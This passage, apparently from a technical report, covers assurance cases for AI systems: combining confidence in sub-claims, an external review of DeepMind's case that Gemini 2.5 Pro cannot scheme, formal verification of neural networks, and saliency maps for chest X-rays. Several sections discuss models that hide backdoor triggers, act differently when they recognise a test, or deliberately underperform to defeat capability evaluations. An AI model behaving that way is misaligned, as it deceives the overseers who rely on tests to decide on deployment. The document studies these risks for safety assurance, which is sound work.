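A case in which every part looks solid therefore leaves a 23% chance that at least one part is false. If the sub-claims are not independent, that chance can range from 5%, when all the doubts have a single cause and the sub-claims are all true or all false together, to 25%, when no two can be false at once. The hospital rarely knows how much the doubts overlap, so the cautious figure is 25%.

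To be 95% confident in the whole, the hospital would need about 99% confidence in each part. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) found the same for a fragment of a case about AI-assisted cyberattacks, which needed 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components to reach 95% overall. They expected this to be very hard to achieve for components that involve judgements about the future, and a full case has many more than seven components.

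In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending two methods of combining confidence in sub-claims, multiplying confidence and adding doubts, for general use, because the right calculation depends on why the author of the assurance case split the claim. A weighted average is appropriate when each sub-claim covers a separate share of the risk. If three groups of hazards carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence in handling them is 90%, 95% and 80%, confidence in the whole is 90.5%.

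Multiplying the confidence levels is still correct when each step relies on the one before. One of their examples is the claim that a developer would withdraw a dangerous AI function within a week. Staff would have to detect the problem (48% confidence), revise the safety case in time (81%) and take the system offline (56%), which gives 22% confidence in the whole claim. The hospital's sub-claim about drift has a similar structure, so 95% may be too high.

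The hospital has worded its top claim to rely on all five sub-claims, so its confidence in the whole case remains 77%. Even a perfect search of the weights, which removed all doubt about triggers, would raise that only to 81%. The gain is much larger if the supplier is obscure and the hospital starts with only 50% confidence that the model is free of triggers. Confidence in the whole case is then 41%, and a search that raised confidence in the trigger sub-claim to 95% would nearly double confidence in the whole case.

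The calculated confidence can mislead, because it would also rise from 77% to 81% if the hospital deleted the sub-claim about triggers. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this oddity in the multiplication method, so they check that the argument is complete before they calculate anything. They regard the values as subjective and use them mainly to compare the parts of a case.

### Evidence that shares a weakness

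Suppose the checker has passed one set of test orders, and the hospital is now 90% confident that it is accurate. The pharmacists who wrote that set then write another. An accurate checker has a 99% chance of passing the new set, but an inaccurate one still has a 90% chance, because the pharmacists are likely to leave out the same drug interactions as before. Passing therefore multiplies the odds that the checker is accurate by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. The odds rise from 9:1 to 9.9:1, which raises the hospital's confidence from 90% to about 91%.

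A silent trial on the wards has different weaknesses. If an inaccurate checker would have only a 20% chance of passing, a pass multiplies the odds that the checker is accurate by 0.99/0.20, or about 5, and raises confidence to 98%. Bloomfield and Rushby use Bayes' theorem to show that, in general, further evidence helps most when a good result would be surprising given only what people already know, but not surprising if the claim is true.

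They also give an example from traditional software, in which testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code and automated code analysis gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. If the analysis catches nothing that testing missed, the doubt stays at 5%. Independence also needs support, and with only 90% confidence in it, their formula gives 89.5% confidence overall, which is less than testing alone. That figure is too low, since the test results are still valid, but it shows the risk of assuming independence without evidence.

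The best argument for including inspection in the hospital's case is that evaluation awareness could weaken every behavioural test at once, whereas a search of the weights does not rely on the model behaving naturally. Inspection methods can still share weaknesses with tests and with each other. A probe trained on activations from test conversations may work poorly on real ones, and two trigger searches designed for the same kind of trigger may both miss any other kind.

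### DeepMind's case that a model cannot scheme

Developers of the most advanced models have begun to write such cases. In one that Google DeepMind published in 2025, Phuong and colleagues argue that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument and tests it against the standards of Assurance 2.0.

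Phuong and colleagues reason that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and the setting in which it runs. They argue from test tasks that the model lacks at least one of these abilities. This seems to offer protection against error, since lacking either one would be enough to prevent severe harm. But a model that deliberately underperformed could invalidate both sets of tests, and the reviewers found no proof that this had not happened.

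The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months and had little contact with DeepMind. Many of their objections concern the top claim and its operating conditions. Phuong and colleagues did not define severe harm. They wrote that the model was for "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also did not specify whether the claim covered the model alone or also its tools and memory. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had meant it as research.

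The reviewers also disputed the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which Phuong and colleagues infer that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither event involved stealth. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike failure exceeded it, with estimated losses of about $2 billion in the UK alone. Both were accidents, so they reveal little about how a scheming model would act, but they show that a single change can get past ordinary controls and do enormous damage.

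The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment. Barrett and colleagues point out that the tests measure behaviour, while the safety claim is that there are no dangerous abilities inside the model. They doubt that behavioural tests of a black-box model could ever be enough on their own for such a high-stakes decision.

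Inspection could help fill that gap, for instance by looking for internal signs that the model was holding back. It would not define the undefined terms or supply the missing account of who oversees the model and how. The reviewers also wanted evidence about the organisation and its working methods, which other safety-critical industries require alongside tests of the product.

Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standards for a real deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it as research, the lack of a full hazard analysis is less serious. They praised the case's clear structure, its disclosure of some weaknesses and the release of its tests, without which they could not have reviewed it in such detail.

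### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, criticise the wider literature on safety cases for advanced AI. Researchers in this area justify the approach by its record in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if the researchers leave out the methods those industries use.

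Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that much of this literature treats a safety case as something a developer writes after building the model, to show that tests have found nothing dangerous. In aviation, by contrast, engineers make an aircraft safe through decisions throughout its development, and tests confirm those decisions. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to cover the choice of training data, the training methods, the release, and the monitoring until the developer retires the model.

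They also find the analysis of hazards weak. Some authors count only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. But a model that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard before it causes damage on that scale, and someone has to decide which harms count and how much risk to accept. The notation is also misused in places. In one published case in the CAE style, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect them. The hospital would make a similar mistake if it cited the result of a trigger search as evidence for "no hidden trigger" without explaining what the search can find.

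As an alternative, they sketch a case in GSN for two hazards: a model that only appears to share its developers' aims, and one that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, they ask for evidence from development, deployment and the period after release. The sketch takes its evidence from published research, so it has not yet been tested against the records of a real system.

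The criticism about timing is sound for developers, who control the training. A hospital that buys a finished model cannot change how the supplier trained it. The hospital can ask for the supplier's evidence, but without that evidence, inspecting the weights is one of the few ways left to learn about how the model was trained. Inspection may reveal a fault that training left behind, but not whether the supplier took care to avoid one.

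### Paperwork that confirms a decision

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official Nimrod Review (2009), found that the people responsible for it had missed serious dangers and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They had assumed that an aircraft type with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

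Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long warned that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety", and they see the same worry in the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's objection that safety cases are bad for clear thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. The danger may be greater for AI developers, who are often under commercial pressure to release a model before anyone starts to write its case.

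To counter this bias, Assurance 2.0 requires authors to look for defeaters (reasons why their claims might be false), record them and show how they dealt with each one. Authors may also write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe. This helps, but people who want to release a system can still choose doubts they know how to answer.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues therefore recommend challengers from outside the company whose explicit aim is to find flaws. The review of DeepMind's case suggests that such challengers are useful even with little access. Each reviewer first read the case alone, and between them they noticed many of the main problems at that stage. Speed is a greater difficulty. DeepMind meant its case to cover immediate successor models for about four months, but the review came out eleven months after the case, in April 2026. METR, which evaluates AI models, has worked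 more closely with a developer, Anthropic, in reviewing its risk reports.

A good case and a hostile review are of little use if the person who signs the approval does not understand them. That risk is growing because AI can now produce a polished safety case that nobody has thought through. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test the decision maker's understanding. The decision maker would write a short assurance case about their own understanding of the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and why the decision takes the form it does. They would have to show that they can reason about each of these, explain it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. Exercises include defending the case without help from AI and finding the flaw in a plausible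 piece of AI-generated reasoning.

They also warn of "pathological coherence", where a case is coherent only because its writers left out awkward facts. A decision maker who feels uneasy about a case should look for such facts and, if the unease remains, record it as a defeater.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI agent to write code. The exercise changed both the system's design and the decision. They devised the tests of understanding, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is unknown whether the tests can distinguish a decision maker who understands a case from one who has only rehearsed it.

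The proposal is especially relevant to inspection, which is often the most technical evidence in a case and the easiest to accept on trust. Under the proposal, the hospital's chief pharmacist does not need to know how a trigger search works and may rely on a specialist, if she records this and explains why she trusts them. But she should be able to say what would happen to the approval if the search turned out to miss half of all triggers. If she cannot, and the approval depends on the answer, she has a reason not to sign.

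## Proving that a network obeys a rule on every input in a range

Of the four kinds of inspection, only formal proof can cover every input in a range, including those nobody has thought of. The statement to prove always has the same form. If *f* is the network, *X* a set of inputs and *Y* a set of acceptable outputs, the rule is:

for every input *x* in *X*, the output *f*(*x*) lies in *Y*

A verifier is a program that checks such rules by searching for a counterexample, an input in the range *X* whose output falls outside the allowed set *Y*. Finding one refutes the rule, and showing that none exists proves it. Often the verifier runs out of time before it can do either.

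### Three ways to bound a small network

Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1. Its two neurons replace a negative total with zero, as in the earlier example, a rule known as the rectified linear unit (ReLU):

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

output = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Suppose the rule is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Interval bounds, the method that needs the least computation, calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. Both totals lie between −1 and 1, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and the output is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the rule, because the calculation ignores that the two neurons share an input. *h*₁ reaches 1 only when *x*₂ is 1, and *h*₂ reaches 1 only when *x*₂ is 0, so they can't both reach 1 at the same time.

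Case-splitting keeps track of that. Each ReLU is either on (its total is positive) or off, which gives four cases.

| *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2*x*₁ − 1 | 1 |
| On | Off | *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 | 1 |
| Off | On | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 1 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

In each case the output is a linear formula, so standard algorithms can find its exact maximum. The true maximum over all four cases is 1, so the rule holds.

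Every extra neuron can double the number of cases to check. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case.

A third method falls between the other two. When a total *z* lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2, so *h*₁ is at most (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 and *h*₂ is at most (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels *x*₂ and leaves *x*₁ + 0.5, which is at most 1.5. This proves the rule without splitting into cases. The best current verifiers compute linear bounds like these for whole networks and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

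### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known application is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it into the memory of certified flight hardware. As a possible replacement, engineers compressed the table into 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

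Each network handles one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLUs.

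Developers had previously tested such systems on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had produced a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be two per million. Katz and colleagues wanted to rule out failures between the tested points as well.

The verifier Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. It gives every ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and at first allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It then corrects these mismatches one at a time, and splits a ReLU into an "on" case and an "off" case only after correcting it five times. Reluplex also tightens the bounds on the variables. After it had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the tighter bounds often fixed all the others as on or off. Reluplex answered each of eight simple questions about two of the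 networks in 93 seconds or less, while general-purpose solvers answered at most three within four hours.

Katz and colleagues then checked ten rules, some on nearly all the networks and some on only one.

| Situation and rule | Networks | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
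| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Four rules that each require one particular piece of advice, such as "strong right" for a near intruder from the left | 1 each | 4 | 0 | 0 |
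| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Of the 171 combinations of rule and network, Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and left 5 undecided. The 35 refutations of the second rule turned out to be harmless. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers later judged this acceptable, so the fault was in the rule. The last refutation revealed a real error, an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the planned remedy was to retrain the network, which would require repeating the proofs.

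The exact wording of a rule matters because a proof covers only the inputs that the wording specifies. The formal version of "straight ahead and approaching" covers only intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. The proof does not apply to an intruder at 2,000 feet. When both aircraft fly at 960 feet per second, the distance between them shrinks from 1,800 to 1,500 feet in about a sixth of a second.

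Proving that the networks obey these rules does not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision. To prove that, engineers would have to combine the networks with a model of how both aircraft move after each piece of advice. Katz and colleagues left this for later work.

### What verifiers can prove now

Progress since then has been rapid. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs verifiers on the same questions and comparable hardware. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 main sets of questions (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, there were 13 verifiers and 24 main sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

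The ACAS Xu rules are now among the easier ones to verify. Reluplex took four and a half days of computing to prove the first rule on 41 networks. In 2026, three verifiers each settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds on many of them.

Across the main sets, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions (94%), proving 1,982 rules and refuting 1,182. The table shows its results on a selection of tasks.

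| Task | Weights in each network | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Classifying images with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
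| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Sorting images into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifying images with VGG-16, an older large network | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

For aircraft parts, some rules require the predicted life to stay within a given range, and others require it to move in the right direction when a sensor reading changes. Other tasks in the competition concern the stability of a drone's controller or the limits of a power grid. Most of the image tasks concern local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same if each pixel of a particular picture changes by no more than a small amount.

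How hard a question is depends on more than the network's size. The verifier proved all 18 rules for the network with 138 million weights, but some of those rules allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most neurons in a known state. It left undecided more than a third of the questions about the small transformers, which had only two or three layers. Transformers, the design behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

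The traffic-sign results show that a verifier can be useful even if it never proves that a network obeys a rule. In every case it settled, the verifier refuted the rule by finding an altered image that the network misread. A developer can act on such an image immediately.

The overall rate of 94% does not predict how a verifier would do on a new network, because the organisers of each task chose the questions. From the 100-class images, they removed those that a simple method could settle. One of the 2026 tasks gives a better idea of how hard verification is in practice. It comes from six image classifiers whose training was designed to make proofs easier. α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 questions (5%) unresolved when allowed 1,000 seconds for each.

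Such training also lowers accuracy. One of the classifiers, trained to withstand changes of up to 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, was right on 83.5% of test images and provably right throughout the permitted range of changes on 66.0%. The same design, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, was right on only 57.2% and provably right on 35.5%.

### Where proof stops

ACAS Xu is close to an ideal case for proof because its inputs are five physical quantities that engineers can use to write rules. A camera network receives thousands of pixel values, and nobody has a formula for which combinations show a pedestrian. The rule "brake for every pedestrian" therefore has no set *X* that a verifier could use. Researchers instead use a set they can define, usually small changes to a photograph that a person has already labelled.

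Another substitute is a second network that generates images. In one competition task, a generator draws the view from a car with a vehicle ahead at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks that another network estimates that distance correctly. This covers more realistic variation than altering pixels does, but the proof applies only to scenes the generator can draw, so it doesn't cover night driving if the generator never draws a vehicle at night.

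Language is harder still. The chatbot task in the table is partly about harmful medical advice, which also has no formula. Its designers took example sentences, reworded each in several ways, and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around each group of lists and asked whether a small classifier gives the same label everywhere in the box. A proof covers the whole box, but a new rewording may fall outside it. A counterexample may be a list that no real sentence produces, so the 662 refutations can't be counted as 662 sentences that would fool the classifier.

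The hospital's medication checker would run into the same problem. "Query every dose above the maximum" is a precise rule if the dose arrives as a number, but the checker reads typed text, so *X* would have to include every way of typing such an order. A few lines of ordinary code could instead take the dose from the ordering system, compare it with the maximum and overrule the checker. Ordinary code can often enforce a rule that is precise enough to prove, in which case the hospital doesn't need a proof about the network.

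Local proofs also don't apply outside their region, which can be tiny. In one competition task, a robot's camera moves slightly while viewing an object indoors. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the task's 100 rules, but the rules cover only movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. If the robot rolls forward by a centimetre, the proofs no longer apply. Even after proving robustness around thousands of test images, a developer may have no guarantee about the next image the camera takes.

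Proof time rises quickly as the region grows. Katz and colleagues measured this on one ACAS Xu network by proving that its advice stayed the same around a chosen input. With a permitted change of 0.01 in each input, one such proof took 6 seconds. With a change of 0.1, it took 14,560 seconds, or about four hours. They also tried to prove robustness around all inputs at once, which requires comparing two copies of the network, but succeeded only on small networks.

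Even within its region, a proof applies to a mathematical model of the software. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the same network can give slightly different results on different hardware. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards did not guarantee correct verdicts. Ladner and colleagues now check every counterexample by running the network in one fixed software environment, but they concede that borderline cases could still give different results in other environments. A proof also does not check whether the inputs are accurate, so it offers no protection against a faulty distance sensor.

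Verifiers contain bugs too. In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. Vibecheck, which researchers built in two months with an AI coding tool, gave none and came second overall. Invalid counterexamples are easy to catch, but a false proof can go unnoticed when no other program finds a counterexample. For example, one verifier reported proofs for all 200 questions about the small transformers, while the winner proved only 123. The designers of that task had removed nearly all the questions with known counterexamples, so the results could not show whether the extra 77 proofs were sound. The organisers hope eventually to require each verifier to write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

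In an assurance case, a proof can fully support a claim about a small component with measurable inputs if a second tool has confirmed the proof. The component might be part of a larger system, such as a filter that screens inputs before they reach a language model. The main obstacle to proving claims about the language model itself is the lack of a precise rule to check, which faster verifiers will not provide.

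### Shorter proofs from understanding

A verifier normally uses the network's weights without an explanation of how the network works. An analyst who already has that explanation may be able to skip most of the cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a task simple enough to check completely. They trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time.

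Their aim also differed from that of local robustness, because they wanted to prove a lower limit on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs. The obvious way to prove this is to run the model on all 64^4 (about 17 million) sequences, which takes roughly 140 trillion arithmetic operations. This gives the exact accuracy, but each number added to the sequence would multiply the work by at least 64.

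Gross and colleagues then studied how the models worked. A transformer uses a step called attention to weight the items in its input. In these models, a number received about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. The largest number therefore dominated, almost regardless of the order of the numbers, and the model copied it to the output.

This explanation made shorter proofs possible. The first proof used the model's structure to show that if the model handles certain sequences of at most three different numbers correctly, it must also handle related sequences correctly. This cut the work to about 34 million operations and still guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3%. Proofs that relied on more of the explanation needed only about 2 million operations, but the best of them guaranteed only 70.2%, and others guaranteed around 30% or almost zero.

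The guarantees weaken because the proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose 100 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.01. If the signs are random, the total is usually around 0.1 in size, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. In a network with many layers, these allowances compound until the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues identified this as the main obstacle, and they suspect there is often no short explanation of why the small errors cancel out.

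These guarantees are still weak evidence for approval. With a guaranteed accuracy of at least 95.3%, the network could still fail on almost 800,000 of the 17 million sequences. The figure also assumes that all sequences are equally likely, so, like a test result, it may not hold for the inputs the network receives in use.

The method may be more valuable as a check on explanations. The study of the video-game chip showed how easily an analyst can mislabel a part. If a proof relies on an explanation, a wrong label should lead to a poor guarantee. Consistent with this, Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same type, models that fitted the explanation more closely had better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method can assess any explanation of a model's mechanism, however the analyst arrived at it.

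*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compares rival explanations of networks that had learned to combine mathematical operations such as rotations. It turns each explanation into a proof, then measures the proof's length and the accuracy it guarantees. More recent work puts guarantees on narrower findings. Hadad and colleagues use verifiers to find a circuit, a small part of a network, that provably agrees with the whole network over a continuous range of inputs. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start with an observation about attention on one input, such as which items receive the most attention, and certify whether it holds for all inputs within a set distance of that one. This addresses a common weakness of inspection, which is that a finding from one input may disappear when the input changes slightly.

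According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), compact proofs and the search for provable circuits still work only on small models. Researchers have so far written compact proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main barrier to using them on larger models. That paper proposes deriving the proofs from a sparse crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but shares its components across a model's layers.

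## Explanations of single outputs: the record in medical imaging

A hospital can use saliency maps to check an X-ray network's individual answers, though it can't use a verifier to prove that the network recognises a collapsed lung. In tests on chest X-rays, these maps have revealed real faults, but the results of testing them with the clinicians who have to read them are less encouraging.

### How a saliency map is computed

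A network that reads X-rays computes a score *S* for each diagnosis. The simplest saliency map, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to deep image networks, makes each pixel *x*ᵢ as bright as the size of its gradient:

brightness of pixel *i* = |∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ|

The brightest pixels are those where a slight change would affect the score most. A program computes every pixel's gradient in one backward pass through the network, from the score to the image.

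The neuron with weights of 2 and −0.25 can serve as a network for a two-pixel image. With inputs of 0.5 and 2, it outputs 0.5 and its gradients are 2 and −0.25, so the map shows the first pixel eight times as bright as the second. With inputs of 0.5 and 6, the neuron is off, and a slight change to either input leaves its output at zero. The map is therefore blank, even though the large second input switched the neuron off. A gradient describes the effect of small changes to one image, which may reveal little about what determined the output.

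Later methods modify the gradient. One multiplies it by the input. In the first case this gives 1 and −0.5, which add up to the output of 0.5. Another, Grad-CAM, follows the gradient back only to the network's last convolutional layer, where each activation summarises a region of the image. It produces a coarse patch of colour that is easy to read.

A saliency map that highlights a collapsed lung supports only the claim that the network's score is sensitive to that region. It does not show that the network recognised the collapse, though a radiologist might conclude that it did. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see that a wrong label can have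 an equally convincing one.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A shortcut is a feature that accompanies a diagnosis in the training data but has no medical connection with it. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) looked for shortcuts in neural networks that screen for pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a neural network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than one without, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

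A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The likely reason was that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues trained the same kind of network on five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the two sources changed.

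| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the differences between the hospitals grew, the networks appeared to perform better but did worse on images from elsewhere. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks were using where each image came from.

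Saliency maps had a smaller part in this study than later accounts suggest. Zech and colleagues drew them for a separate network that they had trained to identify the hospital. That network was right on 99.95% of NIH images, and the maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. The maps show how a network can recognise a hospital, but they don't show that the pneumonia network used the token. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

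In a later study, maps of the diagnostic network itself led researchers to the fault. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a popular type of COVID-19 detector. Like the detectors it was based on, it learned from positive images collected from scientific publications and websites and negative images from the NIH, so it could learn to treat any difference between the collections as a sign of disease. The detector did well on new images from the same collections but lost half of its predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals.

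The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows that authors had drawn on the published images, and the edges of the picture. DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images to test whether the detector relied on features outside the lungs, as the maps suggested. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the direction they expected, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the detector was using the patient's position.

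The problem has continued since those detectors were built. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, published in 2025, notes that shortcuts are not specific to COVID-19 or to one network design, and that more training data doesn't necessarily remove them. It offers tools for checking the images before training.

### Maps of a scrambled network

A saliency map that explains a network should change when the network changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, until nothing it had learned remained. After each step, they compared the new map with the original.

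| Method | What it computes | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity of the score to each pixel | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Sensitivity to regions in the last convolutional layer | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by pixel value | Signs change, but the picture looks similar |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients summed between a blank image and the real one, times the difference | Signs change, but the picture looks similar |
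| Guided backpropagation | Gradient with negative values removed at each ReLU | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Almost no change |

In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible in the integrated-gradients map after several blocks of layers had been reset to random weights. The outline comes from the image itself, because methods of this kind multiply gradients by the pixel values. Guided backpropagation produced maps much like those of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network.

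A second test used networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels and did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, as it might for a network that had learned to recognise digits.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the task. If a picture contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right one and passed the check. This weakens the case for rejecting the method everywhere, but a hospital still can't tell from a map's appearance whether the method works on its own X-rays.

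Researchers still use the check and sometimes infer too much from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer design of image network, finds that scrambling the weights changes the maps greatly, and infers that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Passing the check shows that a map depends on the weights, but such a map could still leave out the feature that decided the answer.

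### Maps against radiologists' outlines

Another approach is to compare the maps with where the disease is. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) had two radiologists outline ten kinds of finding on a set of X-rays. They then measured how well seven map methods and a separate group of radiologists matched the outlines. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. Its overlap with the outlines was on average 26.6% lower than the second group's, and its brightest point fell inside the outlines 29.4% less often.

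The results behind these averages varied widely by finding. For lung lesions, which tend to be small, the overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists'. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was 56.1% higher. The network detected support devices such as tubes very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but even when it was right, the brightest point lay on the device only 36% of the time.

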